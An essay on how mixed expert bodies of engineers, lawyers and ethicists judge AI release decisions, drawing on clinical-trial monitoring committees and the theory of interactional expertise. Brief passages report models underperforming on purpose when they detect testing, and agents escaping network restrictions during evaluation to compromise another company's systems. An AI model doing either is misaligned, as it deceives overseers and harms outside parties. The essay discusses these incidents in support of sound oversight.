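# How mixed technical and normative expert bodies reach sound judgments about AI risks

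## What mixed expert bodies are asked to judge

A mixed body is a committee, board or panel on which technical members, such as engineers, computer scientists and statisticians, must reach a joint judgment with normative members, mostly lawyers and ethicists. Governments, international organisations and companies use roughly this sort of body to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). In a typical case, a company has trained a new model and tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice break into computer networks or design a pathogen. The body must then judge, given the test results, whether the company may release the model.

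*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes release as a decision made once risk has been "deemed acceptable". Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes more than one kind of judgment.

The technical part of the question is what the model can do and how likely it is that somebody comes to harm. Test scores give only limited evidence, for reasons that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, lists in its preliminary report. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Some models may detect that they are being tested and perform worse on assessments of dangerous capabilities, whether or not a person has instructed them to. Methods for assessing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are still underdeveloped. A low score on a hacking test may therefore mean that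 the model cannot hack or only that it did not hack this time, and an engineer has to judge how much weight to give each explanation.

A lawyer asks which duties apply. Some come from statute. For instance, providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents. Others come from liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The UN panel discussed liability in a September 2026 brief about an incident at OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise that brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* and quote its remark that advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation and "what counts as reasonable care". Reasonable care is a legal standard, but applying it here requires knowing which tests a competent developer would have run, so the lawyer has to consult the engineer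 again.

The experts must also make a moral judgment about how much risk the company may impose, and on whom. Suppose the model passed its tests in English. According to the UN panel, current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and the global South is less able to withstand misuse. Releasing the model would then benefit some people and expose others to risk. More testing would measure that exposure better, but no measurement can settle whether it is fair.

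The companies now answer most of this themselves. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds, and the UN panel finds that no standardised evaluation or outside verification supports them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies and found that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

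### Four kinds of oversight body

The most useful way to sort bodies that oversee AI is by what they produce. Some write scientific assessments, some advise regulators, some advise companies, and a few make binding decisions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes scientific assessments but does not set rules or prescribe policy. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and a comprehensive report is to follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

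The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a mixed body only in a weak sense. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted the members' disciplines and found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, with one member from philosophy and one from law. The philosopher is Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna. The panel's *Panel Members* page also lists Sonia Livingstone, a scholar of children's rights, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel jointly with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The members' judgment is also only loosely joint, because the July report represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point in it.

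The European Union's Scientific Panel advises a regulator, the EU's AI Office, and can send it a formal warning about systemic risk, called a qualified alert. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council advises on whether work on a model should go ahead. Fewer bodies have binding power. At OpenAI, a board committee can review safety decisions and the board can reverse them, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only three of the twelve companies it covered had a board committee overseeing risk. A body's role can also be unclear. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without specifying whether they advise or oversee.

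A body that writes reports can leave more disagreement unresolved than one that makes decisions. In its September brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the UN panel could write that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. A board reviewing a scheduled release has to approve it, reject it, or attach conditions, even if its members disagree.

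### Clinical trials and the committees that watch them

Medicine has a much older committee with a comparable job. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and its sponsor is the company or institution that runs or pays for it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the new treatment and who receives an alternative, such as an older drug or a placebo, so a large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the treatment. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment, a precaution called blinding.

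Clinical trials can take years, and if patients in one group are dying faster, someone should find out before the end. Analyzing the data before a trial is complete is called interim analysis. Ellenberg (2012) recounts in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that early investigators looked at interim data routinely, and that it was fairly common for them to stop a trial as soon as a difference became nominally significant. This made false positives more likely, because an early difference is often due to chance. Waiting too long is also a mistake. Ellenberg imagines a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. The difference would have been evident far earlier, and many of the 200 deaths could have been prevented.

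The data monitoring committee (DMC), also called a data and safety monitoring board, has to avoid both of those mistakes. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, defines it as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews a trial's accumulating data and recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor sets up the committee, but it should be independent of the sponsor and of the people conducting the trial. It is often the only group that sees the unblinded results.

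*Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* is the protocol of a trial that tests whether patients with such infections can safely stop taking antibiotics. Its data monitoring committee consists of two clinicians and a statistician, all from other hospitals or departments, who meet after 40, 100 and 200 patients have completed the trial. They see how the patients are doing, but the steering committee that runs the trial learns only whether they recommend continuing or discontinuing it. After its meetings in May 2023 and October 2025, the data monitoring committee recommended continuing.

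This secrecy is a problem because the investigators know things about the trial that the DMC needs to hear, so the meeting is usually split in two. In *Investigating non-inferiority of internet-delivered versus face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I)*, the principal investigators and the study statistician attend an open session, and the DMC members then meet alone in a closed one. *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial* assigns recruitment, data quality and adverse events to the open session, and safety data by treatment group to the closed one. Even in the closed session, the report labels the groups only A and B, and the statistician supplies the key separately.

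A data monitoring committee (DMC) works under a charter, agreed before work begins, that sets its role, membership, procedures and standards. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen of these charters. All thirteen made the committee advisory and protected the confidentiality of interim data. Ten gave numerical limits for stopping a trial but no accompanying principles. One commercial charter let the DMC recommend ending the trial whenever it was "not ethical to continue", and left members to decide what that meant.

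That last charter only makes explicit what every DMC has to do. Trialists accept that a trial should stop once there is definitive evidence that one treatment is better, but what counts as definitive is, in Ellenberg's words, "inherently subjective", and decades of debate have not resolved it. The members must decide how much certainty is enough while patients are still receiving what may be the worse treatment. This is the main reason to compare a DMC with a body that judges AI systems. DMCs also have a long and well-documented history. Some trials have had them since the early 1960s, and statisticians, regulators and former members have written about them at length. The FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness, although many trials do without: *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a figure of 29%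 for protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. The documentation is also incomplete. When Eckstein and colleagues requested the charters of 18 Covid-19 trials, they received four.

The comparison is inexact in several ways. A DMC barely mixes technical and normative expertise. Of the thirteen charters, eleven described the members' expertise, and all eleven specified clinicians and statisticians, but only one specified ethical expertise. Trial participants have normally consented to the risk, whereas few people have had a say about the AI in their hospital, bank or court, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*. Some AI models also perform differently when tested, whereas a tumour does not change because it is being observed. Finally, AI developers design most of the safety tests themselves and choose much of what government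 experts see, and the UN panel notes that AI lacks independent assessment like that in the pharmaceutical industry.

Speed may matter as much as any of these. The FDA warns that a data monitoring committee can be impractical and of little value when a trial enrols quickly and follow-up is short, because the trial ends before the members can affect it. An expert body overseeing an AI company that releases models every few months faces the same difficulty. In the press release for *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, panel member Qinghua Lu says aviation and medicine have learned to manage high-risk systems, but cautions that their practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

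### What makes a judgment sound

Outcomes alone can't show whether a mixed body judged soundly. If it blocks a release, nobody learns whether the harm it feared would have occurred. If it allows the release and nothing happens, the risk may still have been real. A data monitoring committee (DMC) that stops a trial early has the same problem, because it ends the experiment that would have shown whether it was right to stop. Soundness therefore has to be judged by broader criteria, and four seem workable.

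The first is accuracy, which applies wherever someone can check the outcome. The overall verdict "safe enough" may never be tested, but many of the judgments within it are, such as whether a test environment will contain the agents inside it. Between May and July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anyone who had vouched for that environment was demonstrably wrong. A record of accuracy can still mislead if the body picks its cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and a panel could similarly build a good record by turning away every hard question.

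Consistency means judging similar cases alike. Two models with the same test results, safeguards and expected users should get the same verdict, whichever company built them and whoever attended the meeting. People can apply this criterion without knowing the correct verdict, because if a body clears one model and blocks an equivalent one, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. While each developer sets its own thresholds, inconsistency across companies is almost guaranteed.

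A sound body also changes its verdict when the evidence changes. In the OpenAI case, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Responding to evidence can conflict with consistency, because a body that rewrites its standard after every surprise no longer treats like cases alike. Ellenberg's advice to DMCs is a sensible compromise. Members should apply the agreed criteria unless something unexpected puts the balance of benefit and risk in doubt, and those who merely find a large effect hard to believe should have asked for a stricter criterion at the start.

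The remaining criterion is justification by reasons that outsiders can examine. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a review after a serious failure should judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. The deciders could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The dispute over the UN panel's September brief is an example of outsiders examining a panel's reasons. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose this incident, and object that the brief blames a misaligned model for a failure of corporate oversight. The second charge is somewhat exaggerated, since the panel's press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Readers can weigh the charge for themselves because the brief is public, but they can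 see less of how the panel arrived at it, and Tucker and colleagues also complain of the panel's "structural opacity".

DMCs do poorly on this criterion, partly by design, because publishing their reasons during a trial would reveal which treatment is ahead. That justification no longer applies once the trial ends, but one charter in the sample that Eckstein and colleagues collected forbade members to make any public announcement about what they had recommended or what the sponsor then decided.

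## How someone can understand a field without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think someone can learn to understand a field, and to judge matters within it, by talking at length with the people who practise it. A mixed body needs this kind of learning because its lawyers will probably never build a test for an AI model and its engineers will probably never argue a case in court. If they could understand only the work they do themselves, their joint judgment would amount to two separate opinions.

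The idea came from Collins's fieldwork. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in spacetime, and from the mid-1990s he spent about a decade in their company. In *Experts*, Crease (2007) describes a lunch at which Collins noticed that he was holding a seamless conversation with the physicists, although he had never studied physics beyond school. He still could not do their calculations or help build their detectors.

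Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, turned this experience into a classification with three levels. The first is no expertise, which is where a sociologist begins fieldwork. Interactional expertise is enough to "interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse their field. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the science itself. They devised the classification out of a practical concern about who should have a say in technical decisions that affect the public. Sociologists had shown that people without certificates sometimes know things that scientists need, but nobody had explained how far to widen participation, and Collins and Evans did not want to open technical questions to everyone. A body that reviews a scheduled AI release faces a problem they noted for politicians, who usually have to decide before scientists agree.

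### Six ways to read a test report

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans expanded the three levels into a "periodic table of expertises". Its base is ubiquitous expertise, the abilities that almost everyone acquires by growing up in a society, such as speaking its language or knowing that astronomers are a better source on stars than astrologers. Above this is specialist knowledge, which Perlman describes in *The Value of Interactional Expertise* as a ladder of five rungs: beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding, primary source knowledge, interactional expertise and, at the top, contributory expertise.

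Suppose a lawyer on a mixed body receives a capability evaluation, a report on what a model can do. According to the report, a new model completed 6 of 40 hacking tasks. With ubiquitous expertise alone, the lawyer can read that sentence, work out that the success rate is 15%, and ask who ran the test.

Beer-mat knowledge is named after the sort of explanation a brewery might print on a coaster. At this level, the lawyer knows that a capability evaluation sets a model some tasks and counts the successes. That is enough to answer a quiz question, but it would not help anyone decide about a release. Popular understanding comes from newspapers and popular books. With it, the lawyer has heard that models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests and may wonder about the six successes, but cannot tell whether the problem affects these 40 tasks.

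A lawyer with primary source knowledge has read the whole evaluation and the technical papers behind it. She can quote the passage showing that the testers gave the model one attempt at each task, but she does not know whether people who run such tests regard one attempt as a serious effort, or whether they stopped trusting this set of tasks a year ago.

With interactional expertise, she would ask whether anyone had read the transcripts of the 34 failures, because she has heard evaluators complain about models that failed only when a software tool crashed. She could also tell a good answer from an evasive one. She still could not write the tasks, run the model or repair the tool. Those jobs take contributory expertise, which the engineer has.

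### Why reading is not enough

The biggest step on this ladder is from primary source knowledge to interactional expertise, because interactional expertise requires specialists' tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that speaking a specialist language also relies on tacit knowledge and involves far more than vocabulary and grammar.

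In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber, who had claimed years earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a correlation between his old signals and bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looked worthy of a Nobel Prize. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls asking other scientists in the field what they made of it and discovering that he was the only person who had read it. The others had ignored it because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. Nearly twenty years later, the paper still got through the software that screens submissions to the main preprint server in physics.

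A lawyer who read everything in the journals would have given Weber's paper the same weight as the papers published alongside it. The lawyer would have lacked what Collins calls domain-specific discrimination, which means knowing how far to trust particular people in a field. Specialists rarely write such judgments down, partly because doing so would be rude. An AI evaluator presumably knows which teams test carefully and which don't, and a newcomer will hear about it in casual conversation long before it appears in a report.

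Acquiring interactional expertise is therefore a social process. In Perlman's summary, the outsider begins with interviews, then moves on to discussion and finally to ordinary conversation. By then the practitioners are willing to talk about how they really work, and even to listen to criticism. This takes at least months, and usually years.

Collins and Evans argue that a group and an individual depend on practice in different ways. A language of tennis could not exist unless some people played the game, but once it exists, an individual can learn it by talking with players, without picking up a racket. That person comes to understand tennis but still cannot play it. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle.

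Specialists routinely rely on the same ability. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) points out that a newcomer to gravitational-wave physics learns only one or two of the field's many practical jobs and coordinates with everybody else by talking. He also noticed that members of committees, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, don't perform calculations or experiments at their meetings. They discuss the results of calculations, and a fluent outsider can join that discussion too. This matters for mixed bodies because their members also spend most of their time discussing work that somebody else has done.

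### The imitation game

Collins and Evans also made a much bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that somebody with the fullest interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They test it with the imitation game, a parlour game that Alan Turing adapted to test computers and that they use to test people.

Three people take part without seeing one another. The judge and one player belong to the group under study, and that player answers honestly. The other player is from outside the group and tries to answer as a member would. The judge writes a question, sends it to both players and compares their answers, and typically does this six to eight times. The judge then decides who is pretending, rates their own confidence and gives reasons.

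If the pretender has absorbed the group's language, the judge should have to guess who is pretending. Collins and Evans therefore compare two conditions. In the "chance" condition, the pretender has spent years among members of the group, so Collins and Evans expect the judge to do no better than chance. In the "identify" condition, the pretender has had little contact with the group, so they expect the judge to spot the pretender.

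Their first experiments of this kind included colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. If the hypothesis is right, colour-blind people should pass as people with normal colour vision, and they did. Collins explained the reasoning in a Scientific American interview, *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, and announced a harder test with people blind from birth.

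In that test, blind people passed as sighted in 86% of cases, whereas sighted people passed as blind in 13%. Both groups were pretending, so a general talent for bluffing cannot easily explain the difference. A better explanation is that blind people listen to sighted people all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind. Collins and Evans admit that they did not really believe their hypothesis at the time and had expected this experiment to show where it failed.

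Few people took part, however, and in *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) identify design features that could make the results less clear. Some judges probably asked harder questions than others, and some people played more than one role, yet the analysis treated their results as independent. Arsal and colleagues instead asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Separate judges, including sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, then read the descriptions one at a time. The study still found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge through immersion. This makes the central claim more credible, although crossing a street is very different from assessing an AI model.

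Collins's own test comes closer. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read the paired answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two thought that Collins was the physicist. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) report in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not immersed himself in the community, could not pass. The theory predicts this difference between the two sociologists, but the comparison involves only two people. The organisers also made the test easier by banning mathematical questions and editing out obvious signs of style. A similar ban would seriously weaken a test for AI evaluation, where a member may have to judge whether 6 successes in 40 differ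 meaningfully from 9.

In 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions. This time physicists from neighbouring specialities and two social scientists familiar with his work answered too. The markers were not told who wrote each answer. They gave each one between one and four points, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
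|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 physicists and astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists rated Collins almost as highly as one another. They gave their departmental colleagues only 19, barely more than they gave the social scientists, even though the most successful of those colleagues had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers for review committees. General scientific training evidently did not help much. Likewise, when the body discusses a hacking evaluation, an engineer who builds recommendation systems may understand little more than the lawyer does.

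Passing an imitation game shows that someone can produce plausible answers, which is not quite the same as judging well. But when Collins marked other people's answers, he gave the gravitational-wave physicists far higher marks than he gave the other respondents, as the physicists themselves did, so he could usually recognise a good answer. Members of a mixed body need that ability more than they need to be able to pass for engineers.

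Collins did make mistakes. When asked why a future detector should be underground, he believed that his answer was right and the physicists' answers were wrong. He was thinking of disturbances from moving air, the accepted explanation about a decade earlier. He didn't know that physicists had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more.

### What counts as fluency

Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), calls the distinction fruitful but finds substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in it. The complaint has some merit, because the meaning of interactional expertise has changed. In 2002 it meant enough knowledge to do sociology. It later meant fluency in a practice language, and by 2015 Collins and Evans also applied the term to every practitioner and reserved "special interactional expert" for someone who has the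 language but not the practice.

Collins and Evans answer that language was central to the idea from the start, and that the 2002 wording was mainly meant to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously. They also object that Goddiksen treats classroom learning as a substitute for immersion. A teaching assistant, they say, has expertise in science as teachers present it, which differs from science at the research frontier. By this argument, a good course on machine learning would not be enough for the lawyer, though it would presumably make the later conversations much easier.

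Plaisance and Kennedy object instead that Collins and Evans set the bar too high. Their main example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical research and persuaded researchers to change how they tested drugs. The activists questioned the assumption that a drug's safety must be established before dying patients may have it. Plaisance and Kennedy suspect that the activists would have failed an imitation game, because they criticised the medical establishment and did not talk like people with doctorates. If a body admits only outsiders who sound like insiders, it loses the fresh perspective that makes outsiders worth inviting. Plaisance and Kennedy would return to the 2002 criterion and ask whether a person can interact interestingly with practitioners.

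Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the imitation game a requirement. Most of their experiments compare groups, and few people could match Collins's decade of fieldwork. But they do want a minimum standard because without one, they argue, parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism could claim expertise based on a painful experience and a strong opinion. They suggest asking how long the person has spent in conversation with specialists, whether the person can tell credible publications from ones like Weber's without an explanation, and which questions in the game the person would fail. They also ask whether a proposed definition of expertise excludes anybody.

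The comparison with the vaccine campaign is a little unfair, since Plaisance and Kennedy also require immersion and a command of the field's language. But Collins and Evans are right that "interesting" is a poor test on its own, because an ill-informed remark can be interesting too. It seems sensible for a mixed body to combine the two positions. The lawyer should understand an evaluation well enough to notice when an objection is irrelevant, and should then feel free to raise objections that no engineer would think of.

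### Getting a fluent outsider believed

Fluency is of little use if the other members ignore it. Perlman observes that only practitioners can judge an imitation game or tell whether an outsider's contribution was interesting. Laypeople have to rely on whether practitioners seem to trust the outsider, and practitioners may value their own formal training too highly to listen. The 2015 marks support the worry about laypeople. The two social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell a specialist from someone who was mostly guessing.

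Collins met the second difficulty in 2000, in a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project. Barish said the planned four-kilometre detectors would need no further basic research on noise, because a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked how the prototype had been set up. The large detectors would recycle laser light in a way that the prototype had not, and Barish agreed that this could introduce new noise, though he regarded it as a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

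Collins found a difference between the test and the real machine, and asked whether the conclusion still held despite it. We would hope for roughly the same from a fluent lawyer on a mixed body. Yet Collins wrote afterwards that his opinion had no consequences, since Barish had to make the decision and answer for it. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue more generally in *Expertise revisited II* that a purely interactional expert can make creditable contributions to a technical committee, but in many circumstances should not hold the power that goes with the practitioners' responsibility.

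A mixed body departs from that advice because its normative members share responsibility for the verdict. Collins himself suspected that interactional expertise would deserve more weight than it has in pure physics if, for example, gravitational radiation combined with living near a power line caused cancer. An outsider with this expertise might press the scientists to report doubts they had stopped mentioning to one another. How far such pressure may go before it distorts the technical findings is a separate dispute about where facts end and values begin. Crease notes that some sociologists object to the whole approach as elitist and undemocratic.

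### Fluency in law and ethics

Nothing in the theory prevents an engineer from learning law in the same way that a lawyer learns engineering, and law looks like a suitable field for it. Lawyers have a community, a technical language and much tacit knowledge, such as which precedents judges take seriously and which they ignore. An engineer who read the cases without talking to lawyers would not know which were which, just as a reader outside physics would not know that physicists ignored Weber's paper. However, the evidence that engineers can learn law this way is thin. The imitation games that Arsal and colleagues review deal with gender, religion, national identity, sexuality, blindness and the experiences of patients, and none tests whether an engineer can pass as a lawyer or an ethicist.

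The line between talking and doing is also much harder to draw in these fields. A physicist builds detectors, whereas much of a lawyer's work is reading, writing and arguing. An engineer who could argue a point of liability as well as a lawyer would already be doing much of the job, even without a licence or a client. Collins and colleagues concede that they have never settled where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins in fields with no obvious practical component, such as literary criticism. They describe committee members as another awkward case. They find this gap philosophically irritating but think it does no practical harm.

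A mixed body needs to know what expertise it gains when it appoints an ethicist. Ethics as an academic discipline clearly has contributory experts, who construct arguments, find counterexamples to other people's principles, and know which familiar replies have failed. It is much less clear that these skills make them better than other people at knowing what is right. An engineer can rerun a model to see whether a prediction holds, but an ethicist has no comparable check.

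Collins and Evans borrow a distinction from the sociologist Stephen Turner between fields whose authority nearly everyone in a society accepts, such as physics, and fields that have authority only among their adherents, such as theology. Ethics seems to fall in between. People of all persuasions can recognise a contradiction in a moral argument once an ethicist points it out, but a conclusion that rests on a utilitarian premise will persuade only those who accept the premise. So an ethicist can reasonably expect deference on whether an argument is valid or a distinction is confused, but must argue for a view on how much risk is fair, like everybody else.

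An engineer can become fluent in a moral theory without adopting it. Collins told Scientific American that if he wanted to talk about religion, he would look for someone who understands theology, whether an atheist or a believer. An engineer could likewise learn how a rights-based argument works, and where its defenders consider it weak, while rejecting it.

The engineer's main difficulty is likely to be overconfidence. Everyone learns right from wrong in childhood, so everyday moral competence is a ubiquitous expertise that the engineer already has. A lawyer who has never seen an evaluation transcript knows that something is missing, but an engineer who has never studied ethics may not notice the gap, because the words "harm", "fair" and "consent" are familiar. Collins and Evans warn that a clear account of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they do not, and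 familiar words probably have the same effect.

### Who needs fluency, and how much

Collins and Evans used the case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers to work out which group needs to understand the other. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of north-west England. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and the government's scientists knew about radiation, but the scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. It would have been enough for the scientists to understand the farmers, without the farmers having to learn radiation science.

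Collins and Evans conclude from this that two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one is fluent in the other's field. They add that only the fluent group can then take responsibility for combining it, and that the other group needs a representative fluent enough to check that this is done honestly.

To share responsibility for its judgments, a mixed body needs at least one member on each side who is fluent in the other side's field. The two sides could communicate if only the lawyers and ethicists learned to talk about evaluations, or if only the engineers learned to talk about law and ethics. But a mixed body owes a joint judgment. If only the lawyers can follow both sides, they will in effect write the verdict, and the engineers will sign it without being able to tell whether the lawyers weighed their evidence properly.

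Members of a mixed expert body need to know only some parts of each other's fields. A lawyer who reviews hacking evaluations needs to know how testers try to draw out a model's abilities and what usually goes wrong, but not how engineers design chips. An engineer needs to know the law where a legal standard, such as reasonable care, refers to technical practice. The engineer also needs enough ethics to notice when a choice that looks technical, such as setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, determines who bears a risk.

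Even this limited fluency takes longer than a body's meetings allow. Collins and Evans mention one or two years of regular contact for an ordinary sociological fieldworker. A panel that meets four times a year would need decades to provide the same exposure. It would do better to appoint people who already have it, such as a lawyer who has worked alongside an evaluation team. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes a model for this role in the astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community as emissaries, representing their old field while learning the language of the new one.

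An emissary can also translate for colleagues. Collins and Evans say a translator needs interactional expertise in both fields, and even that may not be enough, because translation also takes the skills of a teacher or a journalist. Experienced engineers from other safety-critical fields can contribute what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. They know what technical work involves because they have done it in a related field, but they still have to learn the language of AI evaluation.

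Finally, members have to keep up with the field. When physicists first detected gravitational waves in September 2015, Collins saved the emails they exchanged about it over two days. He knew only about 20 of the 45 senders, and estimated that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could fill most gaps in his technical knowledge with a phone call, but he no longer knew whose opinion to take seriously, and learning that again would have taken years. Given the pace of AI releases, a lawyer who left an evaluation team two years ago may already have the same problem.

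## How members from different fields come to understand one another

Even fluent members can misunderstand one another, and everyday words probably cause more trouble than jargon. A lawyer who hears an engineer mention "gradient descent" knows to ask what it means, but hardly anyone asks what a colleague means by "fair".

American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher-risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups, since similar proportions of high-scoring black and white defendants reoffended. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) traces part of the dispute to a lack of clarity about how people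 were assessing fairness.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In each group, a program correctly flags 80% of the future reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are right. The program's flags are therefore less reliable in the second group, even though its error rates are the same in both. In general, no program can satisfy all the usual statistical criteria of fairness at once.

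### One word, several meanings

For a computer scientist, "fair" usually means a property she can calculate, such as equal error rates or equal acceptance rates. A model can satisfy such a property in absurd ways. In an example from Mulligan and colleagues, a model accepts 80% of men. Its developer could match that rate for women by giving each woman a random number from 1 to 10 and rejecting those who get 9 or 10, regardless of their qualifications.

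A lawyer trained in American discrimination law would ask about disparate treatment, meaning whether the model treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. She would also ask about disparate impact, meaning whether a neutral-looking rule, such as scoring borrowers by postcode, disadvantages one group more than others without a sufficient business reason. Fairness in law also covers procedure, including a person's chance to see and challenge the evidence. These meanings can conflict with the engineer's. An engineer who sets a separate threshold for each racial group to equalise error rates thinks this makes the model fairer, but the lawyer may see it as disparate treatment.

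Ethicists disagree among themselves. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls would accept an inequality if it left the worst-off people better off than strict equality would. A utilitarian would add up the benefits and harms to everyone. Someone who thinks in terms of duties might reject the utilitarian's answer whatever the total.

"Risk" also means different things in different fields. An engineer usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A lawyer working under the EU AI Act may mean a legal category. The Act generally classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose, however rarely it goes wrong. An ethicist is likely to ask who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, so even a tiny chance of harm may be too much if it falls on people who gain nothing.

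There is less evidence about the word "safe." In *The Shape of AI Ethics in Practice*, Jensen and Murthy studied six interdisciplinary AI development teams through 30 interviews and about 450 pages of the teams' proposals and reports. Human safety stood out as a concern across the teams because it was immediate and they could measure it and act on it. Data ownership and police surveillance were harder to address. Suppose such a team builds a delivery robot that never hits a pedestrian but films everyone it passes. The engineer would call it safe. The lawyer might agree that it meets the product safety rules but still worry about privacy law, while the ethicist might deny that it is safe for the street's residents.

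Suppose a panel adopts the sentence "the remaining risk is low and the model is safe to release". The engineer votes for it because the model failed nearly all of the hacking tasks, the lawyer because the company has met its legal duties, and the ethicist because the people exposed to the model have agreed to use it. The vote is unanimous, but the members have endorsed three different claims. They may not realize this until they review another model with the same test scores but a different group of users, and the engineer and the ethicist can't understand why they disagree.

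One easy way to catch the problem earlier is to ask what a word rules out. Mulligan and colleagues use the term "contrast concept" for the opposite a speaker has in mind. A member who contrasts "fair" with "biased against a group" wants different evidence from one who contrasts it with "decided in secret". A chair could also ask each member which finding would make them stop supporting the sentence. Mulligan and colleagues warn that experts who notice an imprecise word often "double down on their existing disciplinary preconceptions" when left to themselves.

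### Whether to define the terms first

People disagree about whether a mixed group should try to prevent misunderstandings by agreeing on a glossary at its first meeting. For *Making problems* (2025), Moats, Holtrop and colleagues held two focus groups, each with five to seven people, including computer scientists, philosophers and sociologists who work on AI ethics. One participant recalled asking colleagues to define some overloaded terms. A social scientist had answered that they should leave the terms open so that everybody could connect with them, and for this participant the discussion ended there. The story annoyed a social scientist in the focus group, who replied that finding out what is unclear is part of the process.

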